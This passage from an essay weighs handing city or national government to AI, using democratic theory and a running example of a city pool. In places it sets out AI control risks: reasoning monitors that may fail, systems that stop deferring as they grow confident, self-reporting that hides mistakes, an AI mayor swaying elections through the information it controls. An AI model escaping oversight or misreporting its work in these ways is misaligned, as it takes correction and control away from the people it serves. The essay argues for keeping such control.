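The evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe is weak, since Axios relied on unnamed sources and the executives who criticised the view run competing companies. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites one writer, Ruxandra Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but "support" could mean anything from letting AI run a few public services to giving it permanent control.

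On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), was that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than have people lose control of their future to get it.

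Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, praises OpenAI's post and also opposes handover, but points out that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong pressure to let a superintelligence take charge once someone has built it, and he thinks every known alternative looks even worse. He concludes that unless somebody finds a good plan for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

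Few of these people were discussing an inferred utility function. Amodei's argument applies to any ruling machine, regardless of what it has learned about people or how. Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems look for the moral truth and follow it even if people disliked the result. If there were no such truth, the systems would instead follow a compromise between the moral theories that people would reach on reflection, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition.

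In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) attacked the idea of a single inferred will. "Nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition that can be outsourced," he wrote, because every person and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control. He was responding partly to the blogger Scott Alexander, who, by Despain Zhou's account, would simply ask a godlike and benevolent superintelligence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* accepts that AI systems would struggle to learn people's moral judgements, infer values from them and find a consensus. It expresses the hope that a system could govern for a while with much less knowledge of people's values than it would need to maximise them.

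### If the inference were perfect

Suppose the swimmer has a utility function, the system knows it exactly, and the city has a defensible way to combine it with everyone else's. If closing the pool scores highest, does the system have a right to close it?

The answer depends on what gives an elected council that right. Philosophers divide the arguments for democracy into *instrumental* ones, that it leads to better decisions, and *procedural* ones, that it is a fair way for equals to settle their disagreements, even when another method would have led to a better decision.

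One instrumental argument for voting goes back to Condorcet. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. At 45 per cent, the majority will almost always be wrong. Real voters' mistakes are not independent, since many voters read the same news. Even the most favourable version of the argument gives no reason to prefer voting to a machine that is always right about what people want.

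Another instrumental argument is that voters use elections to show a government what they want and to punish it for ignoring them. Perfect inference would identify what people want better than an election does, but the power to punish would still matter, because a ruler can know exactly what people want and do something else.

Amodei's argument is mostly procedural, since he says it would hold even if autocracy made better decisions. The usual objection to such arguments is that majorities can be badly wrong. A fair vote could close the only school in the city that teaches disabled children. So most people who value fair procedures also want limits on what a majority may do, such as rights that a court can enforce. A machine might help enforce these limits, but that would not give it the right to make all the decisions within them.

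### Government as a service

Supporters of handing government to AI often start from the liberal view that the state exists to help people pursue their own goals by providing services such as public order, roads and help for the poor. A city would let machines collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cheaply than people. On this view, it should also let them write the budget if they did that better.

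The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this idea its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. He argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves what to do. A person who accepts the authority treats its order as replacing her own judgement about those reasons, not just as one more reason to weigh.

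Some arithmetic shows why this could make sense. Suppose the swimmer makes the right decision about exercising with a sore shoulder 80 per cent of the time, the system does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each decision is a simple yes or no, they disagree in

$$0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.23$$

or 23 per cent of cases. The system is right in 19 of those 23, or about 83 per cent of their disagreements. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she will still be right just 80 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong.

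Raz's test applies separately to each person and each subject, so even a system with a perfect model of every resident might not pass it in every case. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she would do no better by deferring to it. He also excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would put their choice of spouse in this category, however well a machine could predict their happiness. An authority that passed the test would therefore have power over only some subjects, and these could differ from one resident to the next.

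The swimmer's utility function may also leave out some of her reasons. It records that she wants the pool open, but if she has never cared about the neighbours who need the clinic, it may not record that she owes them something. Closing the pool does not help her get what she wants, so the case for obeying must rest on what she owes to other people. Residents disagree about what she owes, and a perfect record of their preferences would show that disagreement without resolving it.

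The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a more basic objection. Someone might save much more for retirement if she treated a financial expert's instructions as orders. This gives her a good reason to follow them, but the expert has no right to her obedience, so she wouldn't wrong him by ignoring them. Raz's defenders can reply that governments are different because they solve problems that people can only solve together, such as which side of the road to drive on. In those cases, disobedience also harms others. This reply works well for traffic rules but is less convincing for the pool, where the city could coordinate just as well around a decision by the council.

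Bentham's Bulldog adds that nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer which treatments scientists should develop, and that most voters know little about what they vote on. The comparison holds for the technical part of a decision. Oncologists can say which drug is more likely to work, but the patient decides whether another six months of life is worth the side effects. A budget involves both kinds of question, and also the question of which residents will bear its harms.

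### Human rulers with AI armies

Another argument for handover rests more on the weaknesses of the people who would otherwise control the machines than on the wisdom of the machines. A would-be dictator today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey orders, and either group can refuse. If machines replace both, a president or a few company executives might be able to take over without anyone else's help. Dividing control between several officials would help only until they agreed to share power among themselves.

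One solution would be to build military AI systems that are loyal to the constitution instead of to any officeholder. They would refuse to help a president cancel an election, as people hope human soldiers would. This would already be a limited handover, because the systems would decide which orders were lawful, and perhaps nobody could overrule them.

People on both sides of the dispute take the danger seriously. Amodei has warned about AI companies seizing power, including a company that then gives that power to an AI. But full handover doesn't remove the danger, since whoever trains the ruling system could give it goals that favour them. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this and suggests an international project to build the system, along with a ban on giving much power to AI that promotes one party's interests. These institutions would have to work before the handover, and if they were strong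 enough to control who trains a machine ruler, they might also be strong enough to restrain a human one.

Refusing unlawful orders also requires much less power than governing. A guard who won't help the mayor close the polling stations does not need to know what the swimmer wants or set the budget. The argument from corruption therefore strongly supports machines that cannot be used in a coup, but gives much weaker support to machines that rule.

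### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund argued in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority* that knowing better than others does not by itself mean someone should be in charge. A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but she has no right to take his cigarettes. Something more than her knowledge is needed to give her a right to issue orders. Estlund thought that any justification for such a right must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thought claims to superior political wisdom fail this test because reasonable people can always dispute who is wise.

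Assuming that the system infers perfectly seems to answer part of this objection. If nobody could reasonably doubt that it was right about what residents wanted, they could not object that its qualifications were in dispute. But they could still dispute whether giving people what they want is the proper aim of government, or whether the city had combined their wishes fairly.

Estlund's theory also gives supporters of handover a better reply. He accepted that someone can have authority without the actual consent of the people she commands. If a flight attendant starts organising the rescue of injured passengers after a plane crash, the other passengers ought to do as she says. They have not agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong to refuse. A supporter could say that advanced AI creates a similar emergency, in which decisions have to be made before any parliament could meet.

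This would justify some powers, such as letting a system shut down part of the electricity grid during an attack. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when everyone is safe. A city can likewise grant emergency powers for a fixed period, as many governments already do, without giving up control of its budget.

Procedural arguments also appeal to equality. The swimmer and her neighbour disagree about the pool, and neither is entitled to decide for both simply by being right. Giving each of them one vote treats them as equals. If the neighbour decided alone, she would be under his power even if he always chose well.

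The best reply is that a machine doesn't have to place any person above another. A council gives nine councillors more power than everyone else, while under the system neither the mayor nor the swimmer has any. Someone who objects only to being subordinate to other people may have little reason to object to this. But most residents want more from political equality than being equally powerless, as prisoners in the same jail are. In practice, some people would also still maintain the system and be able to change it, and they would not be equal to the people who could only live with the results.

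Bentham's Bulldog argues for handover on grounds of equality. If AI systems become conscious, most minds in the future will probably be digital, and keeping them from power would disenfranchise far more beings than handover would. The blogger suggests giving them ordinary political rights. They could then easily outvote people, as Baum noted of AI systems that can be copied, and government would pass to AI without anyone suspending the constitution. People could keep control of the solar system to protect human interests, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

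The same essay suggests that taking part in democracy may be valuable only as a means to other ends. If so, digital minds need good treatment more than they need votes, and people could treat them well without handing government to AI. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would, given how past societies treated those they regarded as different. If participation matters for its own sake, humans' loss of it also counts, though the blogger thinks the benefit to digital minds, billions for every disenfranchised person, would outweigh that loss.

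This argument assumes that we don't know whether digital minds will be conscious but do know that there will be a great many of them. People can choose how many to build, though, and Mowshowitz says that anyone who doesn't want AI systems with a claim to rights should consider not building them. A government that created a million voters to win an election would not gain legitimacy by treating them equally afterwards, and the same seems true of a company that creates a million minds.

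### Decisions that people cannot follow

In his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher worried that people would increasingly live under decisions they could not follow or contest. They might not know what data a system had collected about them, and even if they did, its reasoning might be too complicated to understand. Inferring utility functions perfectly would not help. If the swimmer asked why the pool was closing, the system could truthfully answer with 100,000 utility functions and their sum, which would be too complicated for the swimmer to follow.

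Human government is not very transparent either. Officials give reasons that are not their real ones, and nobody can inspect a councillor's brain. A machine could explain the decision to the swimmer in terms she understood and answer her questions for as long as she liked. Outsiders could also rerun its calculation with a lower repair bill for the roof to see whether the pool survived, which nobody can do with a council's decision.

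This reply works if people can tell a real explanation from one that merely sounds right. Current evidence suggests this is becoming harder. Developers can often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out while it solves a problem. Business Today reports that Brockman explained this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's proposal would have developers focus on this problem before passing the first of its capability thresholds.

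People can contest a decision only if they understand it and someone can change it. If the swimmer appeals to the same system, and it has already taken her views into account correctly, it will give the same answer every time. An appeal to the council could end differently even if the system had made no mistake, because the councillors might hear her and change their minds about what the city should care about.

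### Values that people form by deciding

The economist Amartya Sen argued that public discussion helps people form their values as well as express them. One of his examples was the Indian state of Kerala, where birth rates fell sharply without compulsion. He credited much of the fall to women's education and open discussion of family size, which changed what many couples wanted. If a system had correctly inferred their preferences beforehand and planned for large families, its plans would soon have been out of date.

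Something similar could happen with the pool. Before the council proposes closing it, few residents have thought about who uses it or where else those people could go. At the public hearing in March, they learn that swimming is the only exercise several elderly users can do without pain. Some residents who came to support the clinic now want to save the pool. If the system had decided in January, the hearing that changed their minds would not have taken place.

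A supporter of handover can reply that residents could keep arguing without holding power, and the system would update its model whenever they changed their minds. But people may put less effort into discussions that decide nothing. A juror listens to days of dull evidence because someone may go to prison, and she might listen less carefully to a recording of a trial that had already ended. No city has tried handover, so it is uncertain how much it would weaken public debate.

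The system could also predict what people would think after a debate and act on that, but this would bring back the difficulties of coherent extrapolated volition.

Despain Zhou goes further, arguing that conflict between wills is often productive and that any permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. If the council closes the pool, the swimmer can spend the next year persuading her neighbours and try again. If a perfect optimiser closes it, she can still hope that her neighbours' values change, but she cannot turn any support she wins into a decision. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that AI systems willing to keep revising their values do not make anything permanent, but those systems would still decide when to revise them.

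### Taking the decision back

A system that infers today's preferences perfectly can still go wrong later. People's values change, developers update the system, and somebody could attack it. According to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, human decision-making might be safer from attack, because an AI model is easier to steal and simulate than a person.

Suppose an average year under the council is worth 60 to the city and a year under a working system is worth 80. Each year, a working system has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, after which its budgets are worth nothing. It stays broken unless residents can take back control, in which case they repair it by the following year.

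| Year | Council | System, permanent | System, revocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 72 | 79 |
| 30 | 60 | 59 | 79 |
| 60 | 60 | 44 | 79 |
| 100 | 60 | 29 | 79 |

The figures are expected values. In year $t$, the permanent system is worth $80 \times 0.99^t$, the value of a working system times the chance that it still works. It is worth more than the council for 28 years and less after that. For it to be worth more in its hundredth year, its chance of failure would have to be below 0.3 per cent a year. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small risk matters much more when nobody can correct a failure. They also show that most of the benefit is available without making the handover permanent.

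A popular vote for handover would not solve this. John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A city that voted to hold no more votes would be doing something similar. Fifty years later, most of its residents would have had no vote in that decision, because they had been too young, had not been born, or had lived somewhere else.

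*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the AI systems might themselves reverse a handover, returning decisions to people once a dangerous period had passed, and recommends keeping human institutions in place so that this remains possible. A reader replied that institutions can formally survive while the people in them forget how to do the work. Reviewing someone else's plan requires judgement that people gain by making such plans themselves. If the AI does well for years, nothing reveals the loss, and maintaining unused human skills starts to look like a waste of money.

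The strongest reply is that refusing a handover could have permanent consequences too. If a human dictator took control with an army of machines, he might never be removed. Bentham's Bulldog adds that human values will drift over long periods anyway, so keeping people in charge would not preserve today's values. AI may also become so superior that people eventually lose control whatever they decide now. In that case, it is better to choose a good successor than to leave the choice to chance.

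These are good reasons to prevent other irreversible disasters, but they do not show that a permanent handover is the only way to do so. The claim that people will lose control anyway is a forecast, and the companies building these systems can affect whether it comes true. OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap between AI and human abilities is meant to help people keep control, although competitors would also have to accept the limits.

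### Advice only

An advisory system leaves the right to decide with the council, so it avoids most of the objections to machine rule, but it also gives up some of the benefits. Suppose the council is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent. If the council overrules the system whenever they disagree, the advice makes no difference. If it gives way in a random half of their disagreements, it will be right in 87.5 per cent of cases. To do as well as the system, the council would have to accept all of its advice, and the system would then in effect be making the decisions.

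The council can do better than a random half if it knows which questions it understands well. It might accept the system's estimate of the roof repairs but decide for itself whether a pool for elderly swimmers is worth the cost. The options listed in a report and their order can still influence a decision, even if the report doesn't state any values. The council could ask for the three best budgets under different priorities instead of a single recommendation.

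The council would also have to stay able to disagree with the system. Every few years, its staff could draft a complete budget without seeing the system's version. This would cost money and might produce worse budgets, which the council would not have to adopt. But it would preserve the skills that the reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* worried about, and comparing the two versions would show how much the council depended on the system.

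However, advice is slow, which is its main weakness in an emergency. It also leaves power with the human officials whose corruption worries supporters of handover.

### Delegation that the city can revoke

Under revocable delegation, the system makes some decisions itself, but the council can take that power back. The city might let it set bus timetables and repair schedules for a year, with a limit on how much money it could move between departments. This fits Raz's idea that authority should extend only as far as it helps people, and resembles the gradual testing that Bentham's Bulldog recommends.

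*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* uses Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between two kinds of handover. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make decisions by themselves. In a *trust handoff*, they could do people serious harm, and people trust them not to. If a council lets an AI system set bus timetables but can switch it off, the council has handed over decisions but not much trust. If the system also controls the police, the council's computers and the switch, the council has handed over both, even if the law says it can dismiss the system.

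The rules for ending the arrangement matter as much as the right to end it. Suppose four councillors want to continue the delegation, four want to stop it and one is absent. The delegation continues if stopping it requires a majority, but ends if it expires every year unless a majority renews it. Automatic expiry is safer because the council regains control even when it cannot decide. But expiry is only a formality if nobody else can run the buses by then, so the city needs staff or a rival system ready to take over.

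The council also needs independent information about how well the system is doing. If the system reports on its own performance, councillors may renew its powers because of a mistake they cannot see. The council's control has to come from law and physical access to the machines, because a system that defers only because it is unsure what people want, like the machine in an assistance game, may stop deferring as it becomes more confident.

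Residents could also delegate individually by letting a personal AI vote for them until they withdraw permission. Each resident would still have a separate vote, but this would raise the same problems as predicted votes.

Revocable delegation does not fully answer the procedural objections, because the residents subject to a decision still do not make it. But residents do not make the decisions of a city's engineers and accountants either. People usually accept those decisions because elected councillors gave the officials their powers and can remove them. A machine with similarly limited powers would need no special right to rule.

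### An elected AI

The city could also change its constitution so that an AI could stand for mayor. Voters could compare its record and policies with those of the human candidates, and if it won, it would serve four years. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI, is not yet coherent enough to be president, but suspects it would otherwise make better decisions than most presidents.

If the machine were elected, the answer to Estlund's question about what puts it in charge would be the voters, not its intelligence or its knowledge of their utility functions. No inference would be necessary, because voters could judge the candidate for themselves. The swimmer might vote against it and lose, but she would have had the same say as anyone else and could try again four years later. Amodei's argument against autocracy is harder to apply to an elected system than to an unelected one, though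 he would presumably still object, since he wants people to make the political decisions.

Later elections might not offer voters a real choice. A human mayor gets old, makes enemies and may fear losing. An AI mayor might not care about re-election, which would remove one motive for corruption but also one reason to listen to residents. It could stay in office indefinitely unless the law limited its terms, and a limit would have little effect if the company could enter an almost identical model under another name. If the AI also controlled the information residents received, it could win every election even though voting continued.

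The same model could also hold many offices at once. Suppose a mayor, an auditor and a judge must each approve a decision, and each misses 10 per cent of serious mistakes. If their errors are independent, one serious mistake in 1,000 gets through, but if all three are copies of one model and miss the same mistakes, one in 10 does. A city could require models from different companies, but models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

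Finally, voters would need to know whom they had elected. Companies update their models, and a new version can behave differently. If the company replaced the mayor's model halfway through the term, the city would have a mayor that nobody had voted for. If the company could not replace it, a dangerous fault might remain for two years. The council could approve each update after independent tests, or hold a new election when the changes were large. Under either rule, the council or the voters, rather than the AI, would decide whether the updated model was still the same mayor.
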